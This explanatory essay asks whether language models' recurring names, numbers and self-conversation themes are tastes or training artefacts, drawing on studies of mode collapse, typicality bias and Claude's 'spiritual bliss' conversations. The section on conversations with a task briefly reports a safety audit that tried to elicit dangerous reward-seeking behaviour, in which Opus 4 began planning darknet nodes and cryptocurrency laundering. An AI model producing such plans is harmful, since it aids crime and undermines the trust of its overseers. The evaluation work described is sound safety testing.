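# Recurring names, numbers and themes in language model output: tastes or artefacts of training?

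## The recurring patterns and the terms needed to discuss them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, return to the same few names, numbers and themes when a request leaves the choice to them. In *AI Names*, Voss describes noticing that Claude kept offering the same names for fictional characters, including the name Voss. Voss then sent the same request 100 times to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, asking for only a name for a software developer in a novel. All 100 answers were Marcus Chen.

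The names of other characters varied more. The model named a woman living in York Eleanor every time, but gave her fifteen different surnames. Two thirds of the spaceship pilots had the first name Kira. No plumber's name appeared more than 17 times, and the most common name for "the protagonist", with no further description, was Mara Chen, at 11 in 100.

Names are the easiest pattern to count, but numbers and themes recur too. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found that a lighthouse keeper named Elias recurs across many models when they are asked simply for a story. Gramener's *We asked LLMs to pick a random number* found that models choose 42, 47 or 72, depending on the model, far more often than chance would predict. Two copies of Claude talking to each other with no human present have drifted into gratitude and mystical language often enough that Anthropic named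 the pattern the spiritual bliss attractor.

A neutral word for all of these is *default*, meaning what a model produces most often when the request leaves the choice open, whatever the cause.

### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A full name takes at least two draws, and the second depends on the first. In the York case, the first name was nearly certain but the surname was not, while for the software developer both names were nearly certain.

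Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the software draws a token. The software divides each score by the temperature T, so that a token's probability is proportional to exp(score/T). Setting T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values widen the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and higher values narrow them. At T = 0, the software takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one.

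Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a model has only three names to choose from and gives Marcus a probability of 40%, David 35% and Elena 25%. Temperature then has the following effect:

| Temperature | Marcus | David | Elena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 21% | under 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In this imaginary model, David is only five percentage points less likely than Marcus, but someone who ran it a hundred times at temperature zero would get Marcus every time and might well conclude that it had a fixation.

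A run of identical answers is hard to interpret without the temperature, which Voss does not state. In a larger experiment, described in *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, for a randomly selected male name at the default temperature (1 on Anthropic's interface) and got Marcus 100 times out of 100. For that to happen even one time in twenty, the model has to give Marcus a probability of about 97%. Smith's essay elsewhere puts the figure at 40%, which cannot be right for this prompt, since a name with that probability would essentially never come up 100 times running. When Smith put a fresh string of 32 random characters before each request, the model still answered Marcus in all 111 trials.

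Some cases are even more lopsided. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts that call for an even spread of answers. On some prompts the gap in scores was above 14, which makes one option more than a million times as likely as another. Doubling the temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

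Low temperature can make a model repeatedly choose an option that is only slightly more probable than the others, but it does not account for Smith's hundred Marcuses. Those were already present in the probabilities, which come from training.

### Where the probabilities come from

Pre-training is the first stage and by far the largest. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and keeps adjusting it so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the main run for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 6 trillion tokens.

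Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, because web pages contain both. Its probabilities for an open choice tend to be fairly spread out, as one might expect after training on text by millions of people.

Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. One version of OLMo 3 used about 2.3 million such examples. In most chatbots, the model also learns at this stage to write as one particular speaker, the assistant character. Colin Fraser bluntly describes Claude as a character in stories that an underlying model writes by rolling weighted dice.

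Preference optimisation is the part of post-training that raises the probability of answers that people, or other models, judged better than the alternatives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict those judgements, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs of answers. Neither method, in its standard form, rewards variety, so if one joke about coffee is slightly better than all the others, the model does best by telling that joke every time.

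Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's output on a few likely answers when many would be acceptable. The mode of a distribution is its most common value. *Verbalized Sampling* shows a model answering five separate requests with the same pun about coffee getting mugged. *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that the problem persists because the loss of variety is visible only across many outputs. An individual user rarely has reason to complain, since Marcus Chen is a perfectly good name for one programmer.

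### Why training narrows the choice

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the narrowing to typicality bias, the tendency of human judges to prefer familiar text, other things being equal. Their argument connects neatly with temperature. Suppose the judges' ratings contain a bonus for familiarity, with weight α, and measure familiarity by the log of the probability that the base model gives the answer. Suppose too that training includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. Then among answers of equal quality, the ideal outcome of RLHF is a model whose probabilities are proportional to

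(base model's probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Raising probabilities to the power γ is equivalent to sampling at temperature 1/γ. When γ is 10, the three imaginary names have probabilities of 79%, 21% and under 1%, the same as in the row for temperature 0.1. The difference is that the sharpening is now part of the model, and the user's temperature setting is still 1.

Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce diversity, sometimes by more than preference optimisation does. Karouzos and colleagues took OLMo 3 at each stage of its training, generated 16 answers to every prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. A version fine-tuned on worked reasoning from two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and only another 4 points during DPO. A version trained on more varied examples lost 38% and then 23 points. Both kept little more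 than a third of the base model's diversity. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. The make-up of the data seems to matter at least as much as the training method.

Collapse is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that the output of some models, on some datasets, is more varied than the human answers or other target it is meant to match.

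Much of the dispute about causes goes back to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post from November 2022 about an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, that repeatedly gave nearly the same reply where an older base model's replies varied. The original title named RLHF as the cause. It then emerged that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on that model, and the post now opens with a correction. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, proposed measuring collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in entropy (how spread out its probabilities are). By that measure text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, was more collapsed than the RLHF models. These systems are long obsolete, but the case is a good reason to treat a pattern and its explanation separately, since the pattern was real and the first explanation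 for it was wrong.

### Recurring, having a cause, being a favourite

Ordinary descriptions of these patterns don't separate three claims: that a pattern recurs, that it has a traceable cause, and that the model favours it. Voss writes that Claude "really likes" to call spaceship pilots Kira. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) describes chatbots as "obsessed". The technical paper *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) calls Elara a model's "preferred name and its most frequent one", where "preferred" seems to mean only that the model rates the name as a good fit for the story. Smith treats the names as both tastes and products of training in one essay, writing that the favourites differ between models in a way that is "more like a personality quirk", but also that Marcus is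 simply what a random male name looks like in the training text.

Counting is enough to show that a pattern recurs, as Voss's hundred runs do for one model and one prompt. Tracing a cause requires access to the training data, or to the same model before and after a stage of training. Outsiders have both kinds of access for OLMo 3 but neither for Claude. To show that a model favours something, a researcher has to offer the model alternatives in quite different situations and see whether it keeps choosing the same thing.

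Voss's figures provide a little evidence here. The model also answered just "Marcus" for 34 of 100 protagonists' husbands, so the name is not tied to programmers. For the plain "protagonist", Marcus Chen appeared once. But these are all answers to nearly the same request, and the model was never offered a second name that it could reject.

An *artefact* is a default that is fully explained by training data, training method or sampling, and that doesn't reflect something the model favours. A *taste* is a stable disposition to favour some things over others that shows up across situations and guides the model's choices. This definition of taste is behavioural, so a model could meet it without feeling anything.

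On the artefact view, the recurring names, numbers and themes are by-products of how developers build and sample from models, and calling them favourites is a figure of speech. Coronado-Blázquez (2025) takes this view of random numbers in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, concluding that models are "nothing but reproducing our own human cognitive biases". On the taste view, at least some defaults are signs of a stable disposition that also influences the model's other choices. On the compatibilist view, a disposition can come entirely from training and still be a taste, so finding its source in the data does not show that it isn't one.

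A model's recurring names could be artefacts and its recurring topics tastes, so one view need not cover every pattern. People who take the artefact view of a particular default and people who take the compatibilist view of it may agree on every fact about the training data. They disagree about whether the disposition has any effect outside the kind of prompt that revealed it.

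## The case that favourite names are artefacts of training

The artefact view has more evidence on names than on any other default, because a name is easy to search for. A researcher can count how often "Elara" appears in a model's stories, then search for it in the model's training text. Hamilton and Mimno did this in May 2026, and the argument relies heavily on their findings.

### Elias, Mara, Elara and the lighthouse

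The researchers asked four models for stories: Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter "thinking" version of OLMo 3, which reasons at length before it answers. They ran five close variants of the prompt "Write a story" 1,000 times each on every model, which produced 20,000 stories, or 12.8 million words, for $180. Small models kept the cost down, and the researchers report that larger ones from the same families write the same way.

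Another model then picked out the first names, settings and professions in each story. Hamilton and Mimno kept the 663 words that at least two of the four models had used. They then cut the list at the point where adding another word no longer covered many more stories. The final list had eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven professions such as keeper and clockmaker, and one setting, the lighthouse.

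At least one of the 11 appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2% of them, Elias in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. More than half of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The 88.3% figure is partly a product of the method, since the researchers picked these words for being common in these same stories, and any large collection of fiction has some set of most common words. The rarity of the same words everywhere else is the result that needs explaining.

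All four models share a mood and a setting, and write about lighthouses far more than novelists do. But the pooled figures hide how much their choice of names differs, since each name comes mostly from one model. Gemini used Elias about 10,750 times per million words, and Claude only nine. Almost all uses of Mara came from GPT, and most uses of Elara came from OLMo.

### Searching the training data

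Hamilton and Mimno first checked whether the models were imitating published fiction. They compared the models' stories with CONLIT, a collection of 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021. "Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories and 2.7 times in the novels, a 900-fold difference. The name "Elara" was also rare in amateur fiction, appearing in three of 272,600 stories posted to a Reddit writing forum.

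The researchers next examined OLMo's training data, because the companies behind the other three models don't publish theirs. OLMo's pre-training text contains about 3.9 billion documents. To find the fiction in it, the researchers trained a small classifier on 200,000 passages that another model had labelled. In a test, about a quarter of what the classifier marked as fiction was something else. Such errors would distort the word counts a little but could hardly hide a gap of this size. The same classifier found 78,958 stories in OLMo's post-training data.

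The table gives the rates per million words, in roughly the order in which a name would have to travel.

| Word | Published novels | OLMo's pre-training fiction | OLMo's post-training fiction | Stories by OLMo | Stories by all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |

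Pre-training text looks much like published fiction, so it cannot be the whole source of the names. They first become common in the post-training stories, where Elara is 90 times as frequent as in pre-training fiction. But OLMo uses Elara 61 times as often as its post-training stories do, and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often.

The third step was to split the post-training stories by stage. At least one of the 11 words appears in 3.0% of the stories in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, 8.0% of those in the DPO data and 10.9% of those in the reinforcement learning data. The words are more common in the later stages, although most of the stories that contain them (2,092) are in the much larger SFT set. The rate also varies by source. Stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, make up three quarters of the total and rarely contain the words, while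 a fifth of the stories in a set of exercises on following several instructions at once contain them.

The DPO figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because DPO learns from the contrast between an accepted and a rejected answer, and Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the accepted ones. If Elara is just as common in the rejected answers, DPO would do little to make the model favour the name. The data are public, so counting the name in the rejected answers too would settle this.

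### Why so few stories have so large an effect

Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053, or just under 4%, contain at least one of the 11 words. (The counts for the three stages add up to slightly fewer, 3,010.) If OLMo reproduced its post-training fiction in proportion, roughly one in 25 of its stories would contain one of these words. Something made OLMo's standard story resemble this small minority of examples.

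Hamilton and Mimno suggest that safety training explains why lighthouses and clockmakers recur in the model's stories. When they sorted the post-training stories by topic, they found a great deal of fan fiction about Japanese series, video games and American cartoons, along with crude humour and adult content. Developers want chatbots to avoid copyrighted characters and obscenity. On this account, alignment steers the model away from most of the fiction in its training data, leaving inoffensive subjects such as lighthouses and village clockmakers. The idea is plausible, but they present it as speculation and did not test it. Testing it would require retraining the same model without the fan fiction or without the lighthouse stories.

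A more mundane explanation is also possible. Requests for fan fiction usually specify the characters, so a story about an existing cartoon has no room for an Elara. The model learns which words follow a particular kind of request, so its response to "Write a story" depends on how often the 11 words appear in answers to requests that leave the name open. The study does not report that share. If, to take an arbitrary figure, only 10,000 of the 78,958 stories answered such requests, and these included every story with the 11 words, the share would be about 30%. The lighthouse stories are consistent with this explanation, since they cluster in the more generic fiction. The puzzle would then be considerably smaller, though the rise from 30% to nearly 90% would still need some explanation.

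### How training can sharpen a small lead

Typicality bias could do the rest. The sharpening formula of Zhang and colleagues follows from treating a judge's rating as the answer's real quality plus a bonus for familiarity:

rating = quality + α × log(base model's probability of the answer)

RLHF looks for the model with the highest average rating, minus the penalty of strength β for drifting from the base model. That problem has a known exact solution:

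trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(rating / β)

Putting the first formula into the second turns the familiarity bonus into exp((α/β) × log(base probability)), which is the same as the base probability raised to the power α/β. Together with the base probability already there, this gives

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the old distribution raised to a power above 1.

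Suppose three names start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is three times β, so the power is 4. The fourth powers are 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Training raised the first name's probability from 0.5 to about 0.87 because the name was a little more familiar, though nobody rated it as better.

A name that appears in a small fraction of the training stories could end up in most of the model's own, if it is more common there than any other name. Suppose one name has a probability of 4% and 48 others have 2% each. If these probabilities are raised to the power 4 and rescaled to total 100%, the leading name's share rises to 25%. With a power of 8, it rises to 84%.

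#### Do judges really prefer the familiar?

Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, to form 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. Their estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero. An unusually typical answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher than an unusually untypical one's.

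In four more data sets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these sets don't score correctness separately, and better answers may simply be more probable. In one of them, GPT-4 was the judge. Even in HelpSteer, correctness is only part of quality. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful, and the estimate of bias would include that difference.

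The strength of the sharpening is hard to calculate from these numbers because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the 0.57 applies to the average per token. For a 200-token answer, α in the formula's units would be about 0.003. To reach a power of 4, β would then have to be about 0.001, which is almost no penalty. The data are better evidence that the bias exists than that it is the main cause of mode collapse.

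Elara poses a further difficulty. The derivation uses the base model twice, as the starting point for training and as the measure of what judges find familiar. Developers usually begin preference optimisation from the fine-tuned model, so a more realistic result for equally good answers is

trained probability ∝ fine-tuned probability × (base probability)^(α/β)

The second factor favours names that are common in ordinary text, which Elara is not. Mara is about seven times as common in OLMo's pre-training fiction. With α/β at 3, as in the example above, familiarity would favour Mara by a factor of nearly 400. The post-training stories contain five Elaras for every Mara, far too few to offset this, yet OLMo wrote Elara 78 times as often as Mara. Word counts are a crude substitute for a model's probabilities, but the prediction is still very far off.

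Human judges may also have had little influence on which names OLMo favours. Karouzos and colleagues report that the DPO stage for OLMo's thinking version used "delta learning" pairs, in which the preferred answer comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. Typicality bias can explain why a model would settle on one name out of many, and it may well fit an ordinary name like Marcus, but it does not explain why OLMo settled on Elara.

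### Names that pass from model to model

Other models' writing is a more plausible source for Elara. The SFT examples for OLMo's thinking version came from two existing models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so models wrote much of the fiction that OLMo imitated at that stage. If those models already tended to name heroines Elara, OLMo could have picked up the name from them.

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska, Cassano and colleagues, 2026) traced a recurring name in models' output to their training documents. Claude Sonnet had written the documents, which covered five unrelated subjects, including Roman concrete, drug approval and cake baking. An invented expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in the models' output, as an archaeological chemist in one subject and the head of a drug committee in another. For four of the five subjects, Claude had put her in between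 25% and 56% of the documents, and she appeared in 14% to 48% of the trained models' outputs.

The cake-baking documents are the odd case, because only 0.5% of them mention Dr. Rodriguez, yet she appeared in 49% of the outputs. As in the OLMo puzzle, a tiny share of the examples had a very large effect, but here the extraction method exaggerates it. At each step the researchers compared the trained model with the original and boosted the words whose probability had risen. This works well for finding traces of training data, but the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see Dr. Rodriguez's name.

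The experiment shows that a model can inherit a name from another model's defaults without anyone intending it, but it doesn't explain what made Claude favour Elena Rodriguez. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) collects some proposed origins for such names. Max Read connects Elara Voss, a GPT favourite, with two video game characters, Lilian Voss and Elara Dorne. Guillaume Laforge traces "Dr. Thorne" to a set of science fiction book descriptions that contains the name 204 times. Both links rest on resemblance, and nobody can check them without the companies' training data. Laforge's source also lacks the full name that Gemini 2.5 Flash prefers, Aris Thorne, which Brzozowski and Chung found at a rate of 93%.

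Brzozowski and Chung's own experiment tracked the names that nine versions of Claude gave to invented experts, with 30 prompts for each version. The name Elena Vasquez, which seems to have replaced Elena Rodriguez, appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and in 6% of those from Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. In the larger Opus models, its share went from 30% to 16%, back to 30%, and then to 10% in Opus 4.7. They conclude that Anthropic actively suppressed the name. They may be right, but a routine change in the training data would produce the same decline, and with only 30 prompts per version, some of the variation is probably chance.

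The change in the most common name from one model version to the next fits the artefact view well, since each version has new training data. It does not settle the question, because each version is also a newly trained model and could have acquired new tastes along with the new data.

### Which stage of training narrows the choice

If defaults are artefacts, we should be able to identify which part of training produces them. The clearest evidence is about variety in general, which includes variety in names. Zhang and colleagues asked Tülu 3, a family of open models with 70 billion parameters, for poems at each stage of training and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The next table compares these results with those of Karouzos and colleagues for the two main versions of OLMo 3, as shares of the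 base model's diversity.

| Model and task | Left after SFT | Left after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, poems | 46% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 Think, average of 15 tasks | 38% | 34% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, average of 15 tasks | 62% | 39% |

The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but SFT accounts for the larger loss in every row. This counts against explaining the loss mainly by judges' preferences, because SFT involves no judges comparing answers.

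For the OLMo Instruct row, SFT started from the Think version after its SFT, rather than from the base model. This new round used examples from more sources and recovered a good part of the diversity that the Think version had lost, so the same method moved diversity in the opposite direction when applied to different data.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how many distinct stories a model produced in 16 attempts. The base model produced 6.9, and the finished Think and Instruct models about 2.6. The finished models' wording was more varied than the base model's, but the content of their stories was more alike. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions that skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning kept all of the variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. A developer looking at such scores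 would have good reason to accept the narrower model.

#### Separating what to write from how to write it

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the loss of diversity. SFT teaches a model how to write a good answer, but also what the answers in the data tend to be about, and they wanted to keep only the first effect. During pre-training they attached short labels to each document, giving its topic, the kind of text and the people in it. During fine-tuning the model saw the labels for each example answer, but the training procedure ignored errors in predicting them. The model therefore learned to write good answers from given labels, while its own tendencies in choosing labels stayed as they were after pre-training.

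The researchers scored the variety of stories across eight features, including the main character's name and the location. At 2.5 billion parameters, their method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between data and output, because the researchers changed one part of training and most of the sameness went away. They report an average over the eight features, so the effect on names alone could be larger or smaller.

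They also found that ordinary SFT reduced variety more as the number of examples grew. In two families of publicly released models, the larger base models told more varied stories than the smaller ones, but the larger finished models told less varied ones. A likely reason is that larger models fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely.

#### Fine-tuning can also leave too much variety

In September 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* challenged the idea that fine-tuning inherently narrows a model's output. The researchers measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, and divided this by the rate for the human answers (or other target) that the model should match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the target's. A higher ratio means they vary too little, and a lower one means they vary too much.

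They showed mathematically that fitting a model to a limited sample can raise or lower the ratio. Random error from one training run to another raises it, but it can fall below 1 if the model puts too little probability on the target's common answers. As the model's distribution gets closer to the target's, the gap in variety must also shrink. Experiments on programming problems supported this. Two already post-trained Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people do, while two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Further fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratio towards 1 for all four.

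Opinion surveys gave a similar result. Three of the four models began with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth began close to 1. Small amounts of fine-tuning on real people's answers made the fourth model worse, with its ratio reaching 2.22 at one point. After about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the right level on all three surveys.

This is compatible with Springer and colleagues' finding that more examples meant less variety, if a fine-tuned model drifts towards the level of variety in its examples. Thousands of survey respondents disagree a good deal, whereas example answers for a chatbot may come from one or two other models. The September paper is therefore evidence against the view that fine-tuning always causes collapse, but it supports the claim that defaults come from the data. It is less relevant to preference optimisation, where sharpening is part of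 the training target and more data would not remove it. The researchers also did not test stories or names.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that requires no retraining. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for five answers at once, each with a probability. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. It therefore answers "tell me a joke" with one particular joke, but the most typical response to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a spread that reflects what the model learned in pre-training.

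Asked directly to continue "Without a goodbye," a model began three stories with a woman called Elara disappearing and leaving behind a man called Liam. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at his turntables. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. In Tülu 3, it kept diversity after DPO at about two thirds of the base model's level, compared with 24% for direct requests.

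The probabilities may not be the important part of verbalized sampling. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4, jokes from direct requests scored 1.83, those from a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and those from verbalized sampling scored 3.01. Verbalized sampling's advantage over the plain request was larger for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for many answers and found little benefit. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model did about equally well with both.

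After post-training, a model can still produce alternatives to its favourite names, and a small change in the request, such as asking for five stories instead of one, brings them out. This fits the artefact view, because a default that depends on how many stories the user asks for looks like a feature of the request. But it doesn't rule out a taste, since a diner who orders lasagne every week can also list five dishes from the menu when asked.

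### From a cause to an artefact

The evidence that training causes OLMo's favourite names is good but incomplete. The names are rare in pre-training text and much more common in post-training stories, and there are credible ways training could amplify them. For Claude, Gemini and GPT, the case rests on analogy with OLMo, which is reasonable because the patterns are similar and the training methods probably are too.

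Calling a favourite name an artefact also implies that it plays no part in what the model favours, which a search through training data cannot establish. Comparing two experiments provides some useful evidence on this point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered Marcus Chen in all 100 of Voss's requests for a software developer's name. When Brzozowski and Chung asked the same model for invented experts, including a computer scientist and an AI researcher, the full name Marcus Chen appeared in none of the 30 answers. If Claude had a general fondness for the name, it should have used it for such similar professions too. The pattern looks more like an association between a name and a job, although the first name Marcus does appear in other roles.

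None of these studies gave a model a choice between names. Even proof that every Elara in OLMo's stories goes back to a few thousand examples by DeepSeek-R1 would not show which draft OLMo would pick if two drafts of a story differed only in the heroine's name. If it picked each draft equally often, the name would be only a writing habit. If it kept picking the draft with Elara, and also recommended the name to a novelist or a new parent, the training data would have produced something that behaves like a taste. Whether knowing the cause is a reason to call it anything else is a philosophical question.

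## What happens when two copies of a model talk to each other

A model's favourite theme may take dozens of messages to appear, whereas a favourite name shows up in a single answer. If a human is part of the conversation, it is hard to tell who introduced the theme. To avoid this problem, researchers use self-conversation, in which two instances of the same model talk to each other without a human. Software passes each instance's reply to the other as if a user had typed it, usually for a fixed number of turns. The researchers supply a short instruction and sometimes the first message, and the model writes everything else.

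### Claude Opus 4

The best-known results are in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document Anthropic published in May 2025 to report its tests of the model. The instructions to the two copies were about as open as possible, for example "You have complete freedom".

In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the two instances quickly began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved from philosophy to poetic and spiritual writing. By turn 30, most conversations had reached cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. The instances drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned supernatural beings.

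In one conversation that Anthropic presents as representative, the first message is a polite suggestion to compare experiences as AI models. Midway through, one instance describes the exchange as an arc from uncertainty to "cosmic participation". Near the end, the messages are reduced to a folded-hands emoji and stage directions such as "[Perfect stillness]". In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls a surreal night reading the transcripts and finding that basically all of them followed this path.

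Word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns support that impression. "Consciousness" appears in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one. Emoji use is less uniform. The most common emoji, a shooting star, is missing from about a third of the conversations. The spiral emoji averages 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contains 2,725, about nine tenths of the total.

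Anthropic also ran a version in which either instance could end the conversation. The instances discussed consciousness, thanked each other and stopped after about seven turns, typically before reaching the spiritual language, the emoji or the silence. Talk of consciousness therefore appeared in both versions, but the mystical ending appeared mostly when the instances had to keep replying. This is evidence against calling the ending a taste, because instances that were free to continue usually stopped before reaching it. The evidence is not decisive, since a model at turn seven may not be able to tell where the conversation would lead.

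When the researchers showed Opus 4 the transcripts, it expressed wonder and concluded that such conversations involved things it valued and that they should continue. This stated approval is weak evidence of a settled attitude, because Anthropic found in the same round of tests that small changes in wording could make Opus 4 either insist that it was a person or dismiss the idea of its own welfare.

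### The same ending in conversations with a task

An attractor state is a pattern that conversations settle into from many different starting points. Two hundred conversations that all begin with an invitation to talk freely are a poor test for an attractor state, because their starting points barely differ.

Anthropic's automated safety evaluations are a better test because an auditor gives the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. In one, the auditor was trying to elicit dangerous reward-seeking behaviour. Opus 4 started with a plan for darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended with the characters for "one", "nothingness" and "emptiness" and some lines about a gateless gate. Anthropic saw no other comparable state.

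The 13% seems to depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, so it is better understood as the rate in one batch of tests than as a fixed property of Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4.1 that August, covers 1,160 simulated interactions with each of three models, including Opus 4. The interactions ran for 24 to 64 turns, and unprompted spiritual declarations were rare in all three models. The two results don't contradict each other, because the scoring had changed and Anthropic warns against relying on the absolute scores.

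The auditor in the August tests was based on Opus 4 itself, so these tests were close to the model talking to itself, with one side having a hidden task.

There is less evidence about conversations with people. Anthropic used an automated tool to screen 250,000 conversations between early testers and an unfinished version of Opus 4, and the tool flagged 1,787 in which the model expressed extreme happiness. One group of about 70 consisted of joyful philosophising about consciousness. The screening would have missed calmer discussions of consciousness, but these figures give little sign that conversations with ordinary users often ended the way those between two copies did.

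### Later versions of Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares how several generations of Claude talk to copies of themselves. The researchers ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, starting from variants of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". They recorded the main topic, how the conversation ended, and how long it took to decay into repetition or noise.

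Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of the conversations with Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, were mainly about the conversation itself. The endings changed as well, as three of the larger models show:

| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common topic | consciousness | how much of the exchange is a performance (46%) | uncertainty about its own experience (50%) |
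| Characteristic ending | spiritual bliss (32%) | single emoji sent back and forth (57%) | circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |
| Typical emoji | sparkles, stars, infinity sign, theatre masks | waving hand, thumbs up, smile | handshake, folded hands, wave, seedling, dark moon |

Conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6 ended in single-emoji exchanges 66% of the time, even more often than those between copies of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview 37 and Opus 4.5 0.2.

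Consciousness appears to have disappeared as a topic partly because of how Anthropic labelled the conversations. Mythos Preview most often opened by asking the other instance what its experience was like and requesting an unrehearsed answer. Anthropic classed this as uncertainty, but another researcher might well have classed it as consciousness. The tone changed more clearly, from exuberant to guarded.

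Anthropic defined the bliss ending more narrowly in 2026 than in 2025, so the 32% for Opus 4.1 doesn't mean that the ending had become rarer since Opus 4, which reached the spiritual stage in "most" conversations. The 2025 description included emoji exchanges and silence. In 2026, Anthropic counted only long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and treated plain emoji exchanges and blank messages as separate endings.

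In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet about whether self-examination ever reaches anything certain, and then tried to stop talking. One sent a handshake and promised to leave the next symbol unanswered. The other thanked it warmly, and they went on exchanging goodbyes.

A conversation can also end in emoji without a second copy of the model. When testers sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi" over and over, it wrote serial stories over 50 to 100 turns, including one in which eleven animals fight a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a bare "hi".

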